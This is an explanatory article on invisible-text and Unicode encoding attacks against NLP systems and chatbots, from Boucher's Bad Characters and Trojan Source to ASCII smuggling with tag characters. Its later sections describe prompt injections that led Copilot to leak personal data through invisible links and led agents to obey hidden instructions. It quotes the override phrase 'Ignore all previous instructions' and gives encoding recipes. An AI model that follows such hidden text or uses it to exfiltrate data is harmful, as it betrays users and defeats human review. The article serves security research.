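# Nicholas Boucher's invisible-text attacks and what they mean for the security of large language models

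## How Boucher's attacks change a text without changing how it looks

Nicholas Boucher is a security researcher who studied at Harvard, earned his doctorate at the University of Cambridge under Ross Anderson, and has worked for Microsoft. Much of his research concerns text encoding, the numbers a computer stores to represent text, and how an attacker can use it to deceive people and software.

In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Ilia Shumailov, Anderson and Nicolas Papernot applied this to machine learning. They showed that changing how a sentence is stored, in a way readers don't notice, can make a translation program or a toxicity filter give a wrong answer. Boucher presented the paper, whose title contains 1,000 invisible characters, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2022. In an interview for Scholarly Communication's *Think Security, Write Security* (2024), he said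 the idea came from watching people switch between alphabets on their keyboards and noticing how that habit could interact with the language models then growing in popularity. In his doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), he described the experiments in more detail and extended the method to search engines and source code.

### What the screen shows and what the model receives

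Unicode, the standard for nearly all digital text, gives every character a unique number called a code point, such as U+0041 for the capital A. At the time of the paper, it defined 143,859 characters, including control characters, which have no visible shape but change how the text around them appears.

To display, or render, a text, software turns the stored bytes into code points, looks up the characters, applies the control characters, and draws the shape, or glyph, that the chosen font supplies for each remaining character. For a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, and the model converts each token to a vector, the list of numbers it computes with. Older models had a fixed dictionary and replaced every word outside it with a single "unknown" token. Later ones, including all five open models in Boucher's experiments, split rare words into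 common fragments, so the model receives a new word as familiar pieces. A character missing from the vocabulary can still become the unknown token.

Unless a developer adds such a step, the second route neither carries out control characters nor checks what a character looks like. In *All posts by Nicholas Boucher*, Boucher calls this difference the "encoding-visualization gap". In 2021, for example, Google Translate correctly turned the English input "paypal" into "PayPal" in Russian. When Boucher and colleagues replaced the Latin a with the identical-looking Cyrillic а, the output was "папа", Russian for "father".

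An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. The first ones attacked image classifiers. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can spread a change too faint to see over a whole picture. Text can't be adjusted that finely, so earlier attacks on language software misspelled words, swapped in synonyms or paraphrased whole sentences, and an attentive reader could often tell that something was wrong.

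Boucher and his co-authors altered a text's encoding instead of its wording, and called the result an imperceptible perturbation. They defined this as a change to a string's encoding that either leaves the display identical in any standards-compliant software or alters it too subtly for an average reader with common fonts to notice. They ran no trial with human readers. They checked Unifont, a free font with wide coverage of Unicode, to decide which characters count as invisible, and relied on a list published by the Unicode Consortium for look-alikes.

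Criminals had used some of these tricks for years. In July 2000 someone collected PayPal passwords through a web address that spelled "paypal" with a capital I instead of the final l, and by 2018 extortionists were putting zero-width characters in emails to get past spam filters. The paper contributed a single description of such tricks and a general procedure for using them against machine-learning systems.

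### Four ways to alter the encoding

The simplest manipulation inserts zero-width characters, which are valid but invisible and take up no space. The experiments used three: the zero-width space (U+200B), the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) and the zero-width joiner (U+200D). Between two words, such a character becomes an unknown token but leaves the words intact. Inside a word, it does more damage because it also splits the word into shorter pieces.

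The paper's appendix shows the effect of inserting invisible characters into the sentence "And I think about my father", which Facebook's translation model had translated perfectly into French. One zero-width joiner after the first letter of "about" split the word into "a" and "bout", and the French translation now referred to a *bout de course*, roughly the end of the road, for the father. A second version had two insertions, one of which split "father" into "fat" and "her", and the translation mentioned *ma masse adipeuse*, my fatty mass. With five insertions, the output was the word *Et* repeated dozens of times. The BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human reference, fell from 100 to 19.3 with one inserted character, 12.4 with two and 0.9 with five.

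Homoglyphs are characters that look the same but have different code points, such as Latin a (U+0061) and Cyrillic а (U+0430). The attacker replaces characters with homoglyphs, without adding any. If the tokenizer's vocabulary contains the altered spelling, the word gets a vector that the model has rarely seen in training and handles worse. Otherwise, the word becomes unknown. Replacing one j, one i and one h in "I just can't believe where she was" produced a French sentence about being unable to underestimate the place where the scribe was.

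Reordering relies on bidirectional control characters, which let writers mix right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic with left-to-right ones. In the paper's example, a reader sees the payment instruction "Send money to account 1234", but the stored text is "Send money to account", then U+202E, then 4321. U+202E is the right-to-left override, which makes display software lay out whatever follows it from right to left, so 4321 appears as 1234. The tokenizer passes on the digits in their stored order, and the French translation came out as "Envoyer de l'argent au compte 4321".

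Boucher points out that numbers suit this attack because they remain valid when their digits are reordered. A reversed word in the translation would look like an error, but nobody can tell from 4321 alone that it should be 1234. He adds that models often turn an isolated direction control character into an unknown token and discard it, so the output shows no trace of the attack.

Boucher's experiments used a finer version of the reordering attack, which stores two neighbouring characters in the wrong order and surrounds them with ten control characters that make them display in the right order. By nesting these swaps, the algorithm can encode a string of n characters in 2^(n−1) ways that all look the same, or 512 ways for a string of ten characters.

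Deletion attacks use control characters that remove text, mainly the backspace (U+0008). Boucher and his co-authors took the sentence "You are a coward and a fool" and inserted five stray letters, each followed by a backspace. Software that carries out the backspaces shows the original sentence, but the model's input still contains the stray letters. A toxicity detector rated the original sentence 96.8% toxic and the altered one 8.2%.

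Deletion, the last of these manipulations, is the least reliably imperceptible. In the paper, the authors judged deletions to be largely independent of the platform. On their project website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, they say more cautiously that deletions display as intended only in some settings, such as the output of Python's print function. When Boucher later put such text on web pages, it left visible traces in most browsers. Most systems also do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker generally has to submit the bytes to the model directly and cannot count on a victim to copy and paste them.

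### The attack as a search

Where should the characters go, and which ones should they be? Boucher and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem. Let f be the model, which maps an input text x to an output f(x), and let p be a perturbation, which maps x to an altered text p(x). The attacker looks for a p such that

f(p(x)) ≠ f(x), with dist(x, p(x)) ≤ b.

The first condition requires the output to change. A targeted attack also requires f(p(x)) to equal an output t chosen by the attacker. A slowdown attack aims to make the model take longer to process p(x) than x. The second condition limits the alteration to a budget b. In the experiments, each unit of budget allowed one invisible character, one look-alike character, one swap of adjacent characters, or one extra letter followed by a backspace.

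The attacker treats the model as a black box, sending in texts and observing the outputs without access to the model's internal values. The usual method for attacking image models needs those values to compute the direction in which a small change does the most harm, so it can't be used here. Boucher and his colleagues instead used differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses by trial and error.

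Each guess is a list of numbers that fixes where the perturbations go and what form they take. The search begins with 32 random guesses. In every round it goes through them one by one, draws three others at random (a, b and c, where b is now a guess and no longer the budget), and forms a new list by the rule

a + F(b − c),

in which F is a number between 0 and 2 that sets the length of the step. The trial guess takes some entries from this new list and keeps the rest from the old one. The attacker applies it to the text, queries the model, and retains whichever of the two guesses scores better. After at most ten rounds the best guess becomes the attack. While the guesses are scattered, the difference b − c tends to be large and the search ranges widely. As they gather around a good solution, the steps shrink.

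The rule printed in both the paper and the thesis subtracts b from itself, which would make every step zero. The procedure also draws c but never uses it, so the line is evidently a misprint. TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking language models, includes the method as a ready-made recipe with the same settings of 32 and 10. Its search code calls the standard differential evolution routine in SciPy, a widely used scientific library.

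The attack's aim determines what counts as a better score. For translations, the authors used the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. An untargeted attack maximizes the distance between the new output and the original one, a targeted attack minimizes the distance between the new output and the desired text, and a slowdown attack maximizes the running time.

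With these settings, the published procedure tries about 350 candidates per text. On the hardware used in the experiments, this took an average of 432 seconds for a translated sentence and 18 seconds for a toxic comment. Boucher and his co-authors regarded their results as a lower bound, because a longer search would probably find stronger attacks. Often, though, an attacker hardly needs to search. When the researchers made examples by hand, the first or second random attempt tended to succeed, particularly against classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs.

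An attack on an image needs a small budget b to stay hidden, because large pixel changes are visible. Boucher calls the budget effectively "free" for encodings, since adding more zero-width characters does not make them visible. Most of the experiments stopped at a budget of five, but a real attacker would have no reason to stop there. However, the extra characters lengthen the string, and a program that inspects code points can find them easily. Look-alikes are also more limited than zero-width characters, because the attacker can replace only letters that have a close match in the reader's font.

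### What the experiments found

Boucher and colleagues attacked eight systems on five tasks, with budgets from zero to five. Five of the systems were open models from Facebook, IBM and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and three were commercial services from Google and Microsoft. All eight were specialized tools of their time, not chatbots.

| Task | System | Texts attacked | Reported effect |
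|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Facebook's Fairseq model | 500 | Quality falls as the budget grows |
| Translation, commercial | Google Translate and Microsoft Azure | 20 | Quality falls; examples made for one service also work on the other |
| Toxicity detection | IBM's Toxic Content Classifier | 250 | Performance down by up to 75% |
| Toxicity detection, commercial | Google's Perspective API | 50 | Detection worsens |
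| Textual entailment | Facebook's RoBERTa model | 500 (100 when targeted) | Targeted success up to 80.0% |
| Named entity recognition | A BERT model on Hugging Face | 500 | Targeted success up to 90.2% |
| Sentiment analysis | A DistilBERT model on Hugging Face | 500 | Targeted success up to 79.2% |

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model assigned a 99.8% probability to "Oh, what a fool I feel!" contradicting "I am beyond proud". Adding five zero-width spaces lowered that probability to 0.3%.

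The three targeted figures each come from the most successful manipulation at a budget of five, but they have different starting points. In the entailment test, the attacks on each sentence pair targeted all three possible answers in turn. One of the three is the right answer, so about 33% of the attacks count as successful with no perturbation. By the same arithmetic, the sentiment test, with six labels, starts at about 17% for an accurate model, so its 79.2% is the larger gain. In the named-entity test, where the model labels the people, places and organizations in a text, an attack counted as successful if even one token received the target label. Because that standard is lenient, the 90.2% is not directly comparable with the other two figures.

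The attacker needs very little feedback. In the main entailment test, the search could use the probability that the model assigned to each answer. When it could use only the final label, its success rate still reached 79.6%. The search could, however, query the model without limit. Every call to the commercial translation services cost money, so the researchers tested only 20 sentences there, with three rounds of search, and the evidence is more limited. Examples did carry over between Google and Microsoft, which suggests that an attacker could prepare them on one system and use them on another.

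The slowdown attacks build on sponge examples, inputs that make a model use unusual amounts of time or energy. Invisible characters lengthen the sequence the model must process, and some look-alikes take longer to process than the letters they replace. The attacks at least doubled the running time of Facebook's translation model. Reorderings worked best by a wide margin, probably because each swap adds ten characters. In earlier work, Shumailov had achieved greater slowdowns by inserting Chinese characters into Russian text, but any reader would notice those.

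Boucher and his coauthors compared their method with five older attacks that visibly change the text, testing them all on the same entailment model. With a budget of ten perturbations, the imperceptible attacks were about as effective as misspellings and synonyms. Their advantages were that readers can't see the changes and that an attacker can add more of them.

The one clear exception to the general pattern was that invisible characters had no effect, at any budget, on IBM's toxicity model, the named entity model or the sentiment model. The authors suggest that the models may have learned to handle such characters from examples in their training data, or that their tokenizers may ignore them. For IBM's model, the authors thought the second explanation more likely, but they ran no experiment to decide between the two.

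The second explanation fits the other results for these models. If a tokenizer drops characters that have no glyph, it removes a zero-width space without harm. It also removes a backspace but leaves the stray letter before it, and it removes a direction control but leaves the neighbouring letters in their scrambled stored order. As expected, all three models remained vulnerable to deletions, reorderings and homoglyphs. Homoglyphs are ordinary visible letters, so such a tokenizer would keep them.

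## Boucher's wider argument and its test on chatbots and language models

In his thesis, Boucher argues that all these attacks exploit the gap between stored and displayed text, a "structural difference between what models see and what humans see". He infers that any machine-learning model that takes text from users is "theoretically vulnerable", because every such model works from encoded text and an attacker can choose the encoding unless the developer restricts it.

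Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, put the argument in symbols. Let U(t) be the set of all encodings that display as the text t, and let E be the step that turns an encoding into the numbers a model computes with. Their condition for a safe model amounts to

E(u) = E(u′) for all u and u′ in U(t).

In other words, all encodings that look the same must reach the model as the same input.

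A system that fails this condition is open to attack, but the attack may still fail, because a model can produce the same output for two different inputs. The argument therefore shows that any text model could have this weakness, but only tests can show how serious it is in a particular model. Because text consists of separate symbols, Boucher expects encoding attacks to transfer easily between models but also to be easier to defend against than attacks on images.

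### Search engines

A search engine that compares the stored form of a query with that of web pages has the same weakness. On his research group's blog, Boucher gives the example of a swindler who sells a bogus drug. The swindler sets up several websites that praise the drug, and on each he replaces one character of its name with the same rare look-alike. He advertises the drug on social media under the same altered name. A cautious customer copies the name into a search engine, which returns the swindler's pages because no others contain that spelling. Regulators who type the name on a keyboard are unlikely to find those pages.

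Boucher tested the idea with Luca Pajola, Shumailov, Anderson and Mauro Conti in *Boosting Big Brother* (2023). They copied 100 articles from Simple Wikipedia, an edition in basic English, to their own website. Each article appeared in eight versions, one plain and seven with altered text. They then checked whether a search for the plain title missed the altered page, and whether a search for the altered title returned it among the first results.

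On Google, plain searches found none of the pages with direction overrides or homoglyphs, while altered searches found 98% of the pages with overrides and 97% of those with homoglyphs. Two of the three zero-width characters, the joiner and the non-joiner, hid almost no pages. Google had not always ignored these characters. In Boucher's early research, a search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with 250 zero-width joiners returned none. On Bing, plain searches missed every page that contained zero-width characters or homoglyphs, and altered searches found between 71% and 93% of them.

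These searches covered only the researchers' own site, where a planted page did not compete with outside pages. In a separate test on the open web, they inserted up to nine characters at random places in 100 ordinary questions. With nine direction controls, 99% of Google's original top results and 98% of Bing's disappeared. That test used no planted pages, so neither experiment carried out the drug scheme from start to finish. The scheme works only on customers who copy the name, and Boucher accepts that some will retype it or go straight to a source they trust.

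### Source code

Boucher and Anderson's Trojan Source attack applies the argument to compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run. A control character at a random place in a program usually causes an error, but most programming languages allow any character inside comments, which the compiler skips, and inside strings, which are text that the program handles as data. An attacker can put direction controls there, and their effect on the display continues past the end of the comment or string.

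The attack relies on controls called isolates, which group characters into a block that moves as a unit. If an attacker stores the blocks "abc" and "def" inside a right-to-left isolate, the screen shows "def" first and "abc" second, with the letters of each block still in their normal order. The attacker can nest such blocks to rearrange a line until it looks like different valid code.

In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson demonstrate this with a short C program. A reviewer sees the comment "begin admins only", then a test of whether the user is an administrator, then a command that prints "You are an admin." In the stored order, the test is inside the comment, so the compiler skips it and the program prints the message for everyone. A Python example hides a "return" command at the end of what looks like a description of a function. The function appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance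 of 100, but it stops before the subtraction, so the balance stays at 100.

Boucher built working examples in twelve programming languages. An attacker could submit such code to an open-source project or post it on a help forum for programmers to copy, since the control characters survive copying and pasting in most modern software. Boucher's argument is strongest here because a compiler follows the stored order exactly, so the attacker knows in advance what the program will do. A language model may or may not change its answer when its input changes.

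### The 2023 test on Bing and Bard

In their slides on Trojan Source, Boucher and Anderson list *Bad Characters* under the heading "LLMs", although the systems studied in that paper were translators and classifiers. Boucher's direct evidence on chatbots comes from the search project. In 2023, he and his colleagues tested Bing's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini.

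A script sent each chatbot the article titles from the test site, in plain and altered form, and opened a new conversation for every title. Both chatbots listed web sources with their answers. Let S(x) be the set of sources cited for the plain title x, and S(x′) the set cited for the altered title x′. The researchers calculated a disruption score,

1 − |S(x) ∩ S(x′)| / |S(x)|,

which is the share of the original sources that no longer appear. They also compared the wording of the answers using chrF, a score for how many short character sequences two texts have in common.

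| Alteration of the title | Sources lost, Bing | Sources lost, Bard | Fall in chrF, Bing | Fall in chrF, Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction override, letters stored backwards | 100% | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Homoglyph for each character | 93% | 100% | 85% | 88% |
| Stray letters with backspace or delete | 33–35% | 36–40% | 39–40% | 61–62% |
| Zero-width characters between all letters | 18–27% | 23–37% | 30–36% | 52–61% |

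The researchers altered the titles heavily. For the override, they stored the whole title in reverse, so a chatbot received "noom" where a reader saw "moon". They chose the homoglyphs at random, so some may have looked odd on screen. In their tests of Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, they had also tried hand-picked homoglyphs to make the differences less visible.

The lower scores in the table are harder to interpret because chatbots often vary their answers when someone repeats a question. The plain titles, which served as the control, had a disruption score of zero, as one would expect if the researchers compared each plain answer with itself. The thesis doesn't mention testing the plain titles twice, so some of the 18% to 37% for zero-width characters may be ordinary variation. Such variation can hardly account for the loss of every source. But a new list of sources doesn't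 prove that the answer was wrong, and the researchers didn't grade the answers for accuracy.

### How a large language model receives a rare character

When a tokenizer replaces a character with an "unknown" token, the model can't tell which character it was. Many large language models avoid this with byte-level tokenizers, as OpenAI's GPT models have done since GPT-2 in 2019. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, writes each code point as one to four bytes. A byte-level tokenizer starts with a token for each of the 256 possible byte values and adds longer tokens for byte sequences that are common in its training text. It can therefore represent any character without an unknown token.

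The zero-width space, for example, consists of the three bytes E2, 80 and 8B. It reaches the model intact, as one token or several depending on the vocabulary. The extra tokens may break up a word and cause the model to misinterpret the text. But if the character appeared often enough in the training data, the model may have learned what it represents. It can then process the text correctly despite the extra tokens, or even decode a message written in invisible characters.

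One of the models in *Bad Characters* already worked this way. Facebook's RoBERTa uses GPT-2's tokenizer, and five zero-width spaces were enough to reverse its classification of whether two sentences contradicted each other. Boucher doubts that better tokenizers alone can solve the problem. Even if a vocabulary includes the invisible characters, he argues, the altered text still differs from most of the model's training data. Better tokenizers also would not stop reordering attacks, because the tokens would still arrive in the wrong order.

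### Later tests on code and text messages

Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, tested three now-outdated OpenAI models on code altered with Boucher's four manipulations. They paired each of 300 JavaScript solutions to programming exercises with the description of its exercise and asked whether the code matched the description, which it always did. They altered between 20% and 100% of the code, starting from the beginning.

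All three models answered correctly whenever the code was clean. The two versions of GPT-3.5 got worse as the alterations increased. When the researchers altered all of the code, the older version was right 15% of the time with deletions, 16% with reordering, 48% with invisible characters and 68% with homoglyphs. The homoglyph figure isn't strictly comparable, because its percentage altered counts only characters that have an exact look-alike. GPT-4o, the newest of the three, answered no almost every time, even at the lowest level of alteration. It gave the expected answer to 51 of 6,000 altered prompts.

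Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had a safeguard that detected special characters and rejected the code, but they acknowledge that their design can't show why it answered no. A simpler explanation is that the model may have judged the stored text literally. Most programming languages reject control characters outside comments and strings, so much of the altered code would not have run, and a model could reasonably answer that it didn't match the description. The experiment counts that answer as an error because it treats the code as it appears to a reader as the correct version.

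Text messages are a more practical test, because an attack works there only if the altered characters survive delivery. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent ten messages of each type from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and an iPhone, over both ordinary SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact and displayed correctly. The messaging app corrupted the direction overrides as the sender typed the message, which rules out the manipulation that had done the most damage to the chatbots.

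The researchers then altered 300 spam messages and tested several spam filters on both versions. Mezo, the best of three phone apps, caught 89.6% of the original messages, 42.6% of those with invisible characters and 41.2% of those with homoglyphs. The other two apps' detection rates fell from just under 80% to between 40% and 46%. These were specialized filters, so the results don't show how a chatbot would handle the same messages.

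Salman and colleagues also tested small open models, and invisible characters affected them very differently. One based on DistilBERT still caught 91.3% of the altered spam, down from 97.7%, while one based on RoBERTa fell from 99.7% to 17.6%. This difference would make sense if DistilBERT's tokenizer drops invisible characters and RoBERTa's passes them on as bytes. But tokenizers can't explain everything, because a model based on BERT, which DistilBERT was trained to imitate, fell from 78.3% to 55.6%. Results were more uniform with homoglyphs, and the DistilBERT and RoBERTa models both caught less than a third of the spam.

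### Models that read text as images

If the problem comes from the difference between stored and displayed text, a model that works from the displayed text should be safe. Some models take an image of the text as input. Others can be fitted with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts an image of the text into plain characters. All invisible changes then disappear before the model processes the text, so the condition E(u) = E(u′) holds.

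In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues attacked such systems with combining diacritical marks, characters that add an accent or similar sign to the letter before them. The marks are visible, so these attacks fall outside Boucher's definition of an imperceptible perturbation. The researchers chose the marks and their positions with the same evolutionary search as before, and made 500 examples for each system at each budget.

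With up to five marks per text, the translation quality of a French system protected by OCR fell from 60.9 to 24.2 on the chrF scale. A German-to-English model that worked directly from images fell from 57.9 to 24.5. IBM's toxicity classifier, also behind OCR, fell from 87.6% to 31.8% accuracy, and two marks were enough to make it worse than guessing. The largest drop, from 67.6 to 5.0, was in a question-answering model built on Google's CANINE, which learns directly from code points rather than images.

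This time the researchers tested human readers. They asked 200 people online to retype five accented sentences and judge whether twelve others were toxic, then discarded six careless responses. Between 93.3% and 97.9% of the remaining participants retyped the sentences correctly. Agreement with the official toxicity labels ranged from 80.4% to 99.5% across the twelve sentences, six of which the OCR-protected classifier had got wrong. Agreement was lowest for "this band sucks anyways", perhaps because people read it correctly but disagreed about whether it was toxic. Every sentence carried marks, so the survey can't show how much the marks reduced accuracy.

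This weakness differs slightly from the one Boucher first described. In the earlier attacks, a person and a model received different versions of a text. With accents, both receive the same image, but the person ignores the marks while the model processes them as part of the letters. A model that reads text from the screen therefore avoids the encoding problem but is still vulnerable to the older problem of adversarial images.

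### When the model guesses the missing text

Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found that newer chatbots can often understand text despite homoglyphs. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, they tried to create homework questions that students couldn't solve by pasting them into a chatbot. Replacing characters in a well-known question had little effect. ChatGPT and Gemini still solved one problem after the researchers had altered nearly every character, when people had difficulty reading it.

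The researchers attribute this to memory. Many homework questions come from popular textbooks, and a model that has seen them in training can restore missing words. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from a standard question about rational and irrational numbers, the chatbots put it back without comment.

They then exploited this tendency. They changed a familiar question slightly, for instance by writing 7x in place of x, and replaced the 7 with a look-alike that the chatbot couldn't identify when asked directly. ChatGPT ignored the character and solved the textbook version with x. In a puzzle about measuring water with an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6. A student would read "6-gallon", but Gemini used the usual 8.

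Alexander and colleagues report that they fooled both chatbots on every question, taking an average of 1.54 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.67 with Gemini and altering about three characters per attempt. However, the paper doesn't identify the model versions, and it gives the number of questions as 69 in the text but 164 in the charts. The researchers also judged themselves whether the altered questions were readable. They revised each question until the chatbot failed, up to twelve times, so their result shows what a persistent attacker can achieve but is weak evidence of how often a random substitution would work.

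In Boucher's experiments, the damage usually grew with the number of altered characters, but in the ChatGPT test, extra changes sometimes helped the model. When the researchers replaced every 1 in the numerators of a series with a look-alike of 7, ChatGPT read the symbol as π, treated it as a common factor and continued the analysis. When they replaced only the first 1, it replied that some symbols hadn't displayed properly and solved the standard textbook series instead.

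## Instructions hidden in invisible Unicode characters

In the attacks described so far, the model receives an altered version of the text that a person reads. ASCII smuggling, a technique that became widely known in January 2024, gives the model a second text that the person can't see. It usually relies on tag characters, which occupy the Unicode block from U+E0000 to U+E007F. ASCII is an older set of 128 characters that covers English letters, digits and common punctuation, and the tag block contains an invisible counterpart of each printable ASCII character.

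The block was originally meant for labels that identify a text's language to software. Unicode later deprecated that use, but some of the characters now form part of flag emoji. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) explain in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that the Welsh flag consists of a black flag (U+1F3F4), five tag characters that spell "gbwls", and a closing tag, U+E007F. The flags of England and Scotland work the same way. Software that doesn't support tag characters normally displays nothing in their place.

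Adding E0000 to an ASCII character's code in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation used for code points, gives its tag counterpart. The code for H is 48 and the code for i is 69, so "Hi" becomes U+E0048 U+E0069. Subtracting E0000 recovers the original. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* shows how this hides text, using a small file. A browser displays an empty pair of square brackets, but a program that lists the code points shows twelve tag characters between them, which spell "Language Log".

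### A second text for the model

Boucher's attacks work when a model misinterprets its input, whereas ASCII smuggling requires the model to recognize tag characters as letters and follow the instruction they spell. The attacker writes the instruction and converts it into tag characters, without needing to search for a damaging combination of characters as Boucher's algorithm does.

A byte-level tokenizer passes tag characters on to the model. Each one takes up four bytes. The first two are always the same, and the last two contain the ASCII code. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, suspects that models learned to read these characters from examples in their training data. He also expects more capable models to decode hidden text more reliably. If he is right, the progress that helps a model cope with sentences altered by Boucher's methods could also make it more vulnerable to instructions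 hidden in tag characters.

Boucher's published experiments don't use tag characters; later researchers connected the two techniques. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) lists both Boucher and Anderson's Trojan Source attack and Rehberger's work on tag characters as research he builds on. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) discusses *Bad Characters* and the tag block under one heading.

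### From a demonstration to an attack on Copilot

Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, gave the first widely noticed demonstration. He showed that ordinary-looking text pasted into ChatGPT could contain an invisible instruction that made the chatbot create a picture with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. A few days later, Rehberger described the demonstration in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* and released a web page that converts text to tag characters and back.

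Rehberger also pointed out that models can write tag characters as well as read them. He built a custom version of ChatGPT that took a user's text and printed it invisibly between the words START and END. An attacker could therefore use the technique to give a model hidden instructions or to extract data. The technique also weakens the common safeguard of having a person approve an AI system's actions, because that person may approve or forward a text without seeing everything in it.

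In August 2024, Rehberger published an attack on Microsoft Copilot that used tag characters to steal data. A prompt injection caused the assistant to disclose personal information, which, according to Graves, left through hidden hyperlinks. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, Rehberger explains that the general method is to append the data to a web address in invisible characters. A user who follows such a link sends the hidden text to whoever runs the website. Language Log cites a news report of 27 August 2024 that Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

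In 2025, Rehberger found that Amp, a coding agent made by Sourcegraph, also obeyed instructions in tag characters, and the company fixed the problem. In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, he writes that many applications built on models that understand these instructions, such as Claude, have the same weakness.

Other invisible characters can also carry messages. Zero-width binary encoding uses one invisible character for 0 and another for 1, and writes each letter as eight of them. This is wasteful, but it can represent any data with only two distinct characters. Another method uses variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of a character, such as an emoji. Unicode has 256 of them, enough to give each possible byte value its own selector. According to Embrace The Red, models often interpret tag characters directly as instructions, but an attacker using the other encodings may have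 to explain the code or rely on the model to run a decoding program.

### The Reverse CAPTCHA experiment

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and machines supposedly can't. Graves named his test Reverse CAPTCHA because it hides a message that only the machine can read. He wrote 30 trivia questions and inserted an invisible instruction between the first and second words of each, telling the model to reply with a particular wrong answer. An output counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

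He encoded the instruction either in tag characters or in zero-width binary, where "Reply VIOLET" takes up 96 invisible characters. He also varied what the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, revealed about it:

- nothing;
- which code points were present and that they contained a hidden instruction;
- the complete decoding rules;
- the complete rules, with the hidden text now reading "Ignore all previous instructions" followed by the wrong answer.

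Including the plain questions used as a control, there were 270 test cases. Graves gave them to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code, and repeated each at least three times. He graded 8,308 outputs in total.

The first two columns of figures below combine both encodings and all four levels of hint. The last two combine the runs with and without the tool.

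| Model | Compliance without tool | Compliance with tool | Zero-width binary | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The paper also ranks the models by compliance when they have the tool, but the rates in that ranking are much lower than those in the table. Claude Haiku's rate, for example, is 25.0%, exactly the average of its two rates in the table, so the ranking probably mixes runs with and without the tool.

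The tool made such a difference because a model could decode the characters with a line of code that subtracted E0000 from each, instead of having to recognize them. But the tool helped little unless the model also had a hint. With neither, compliance was at most 1.1% for any model. With the tool and no hint, it ranged from 0% to 11%. With both, it reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

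These high rates show that the models could decode a hidden instruction and often followed it once the system prompt had drawn attention to it. An ordinary attacker, who controls only a web page or an email, can't add decoding rules to the system prompt, so the rates without hints are the relevant ones for such attacks. Graves argues that the hinted tests represent a stronger attacker, who can influence part of the prompt, for example by writing the description of a tool that an agent uses. An attacker could also put the rules in the document itself, but visible rules would reveal the attack.

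Other features of the design limit the comparison with real attacks. The hidden instruction was part of the user's own question, not of a document the model had retrieved, and following it meant only giving a wrong trivia answer. The automatic grading also missed some valid answers. With the tool, Haiku's accuracy on the plain questions fell from 82% to 62%, which Graves attributes to the grader mis-scoring long replies.

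The effect of the more aggressive wording is hard to judge. Compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet. Graves suggests that Opus and GPT-5.2 had learned to resist phrases such as "Ignore all previous instructions". The aggressive version always came with full decoding rules, while the rates for the plain version appear to include the tests without hints. This extra help may explain Sonnet's increase. It also makes the declines for Opus and GPT-5.2 more convincing, since they occurred despite it.

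The two companies' models also differed in which encoding they could read. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus followed every instruction in tag characters but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width binary. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% in zero-width binary and almost none in tag characters. Graves suspects differences in the tokenizers or training data. OpenAI may also have removed the tag characters before they reached the model, which is how Aiersilan and colleagues explain similar results in their own tests.

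### Marked homework and newer models

Aiersilan and colleagues use the technique to detect copied homework. Their free web tool, SteganoPrompt, lets a teacher add an invisible instruction to an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot and the chatbot follows the instruction, its answer begins with a reminder about honest work and ends with a fixed code. The teacher can then search the submitted work for that code.

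The hidden text usually reaches students intact. It survived in Word, Google Docs, PDF files, email and the main online learning platforms, but X and some versions of Apple Notes removed it. A student can avoid the trap by retyping the assignment or deleting the code from the answer, so its absence proves nothing. The researchers recommend telling students about the policy in advance and treating a match as a reason for a conversation, not proof of misconduct.

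To see which chatbots would follow the hidden instructions, they ran four tasks three times each on every model, finishing by the end of July 2026. Claude, Gemini, Grok and Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, produced the code every time. The latest GPT-5 models never did, and neither did Qwen2.5-72B, even though it received the hidden characters. The published ratings combine these results with reports from companies and other researchers.

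The high compliance seems to contradict Graves, who found that Claude models almost never followed a hidden instruction without a hint, but the tasks differed. Graves's instruction conflicted with the user's question, and an answer that contained both the right and the wrong reply didn't count as following it. The homework instruction only required additions, so a chatbot could complete the assignment and obey the hidden text as well. The homework study also tested Claude in its ordinary chat interface, whereas Graves used the developer API. Neither study varied these conditions to find out which mattered.

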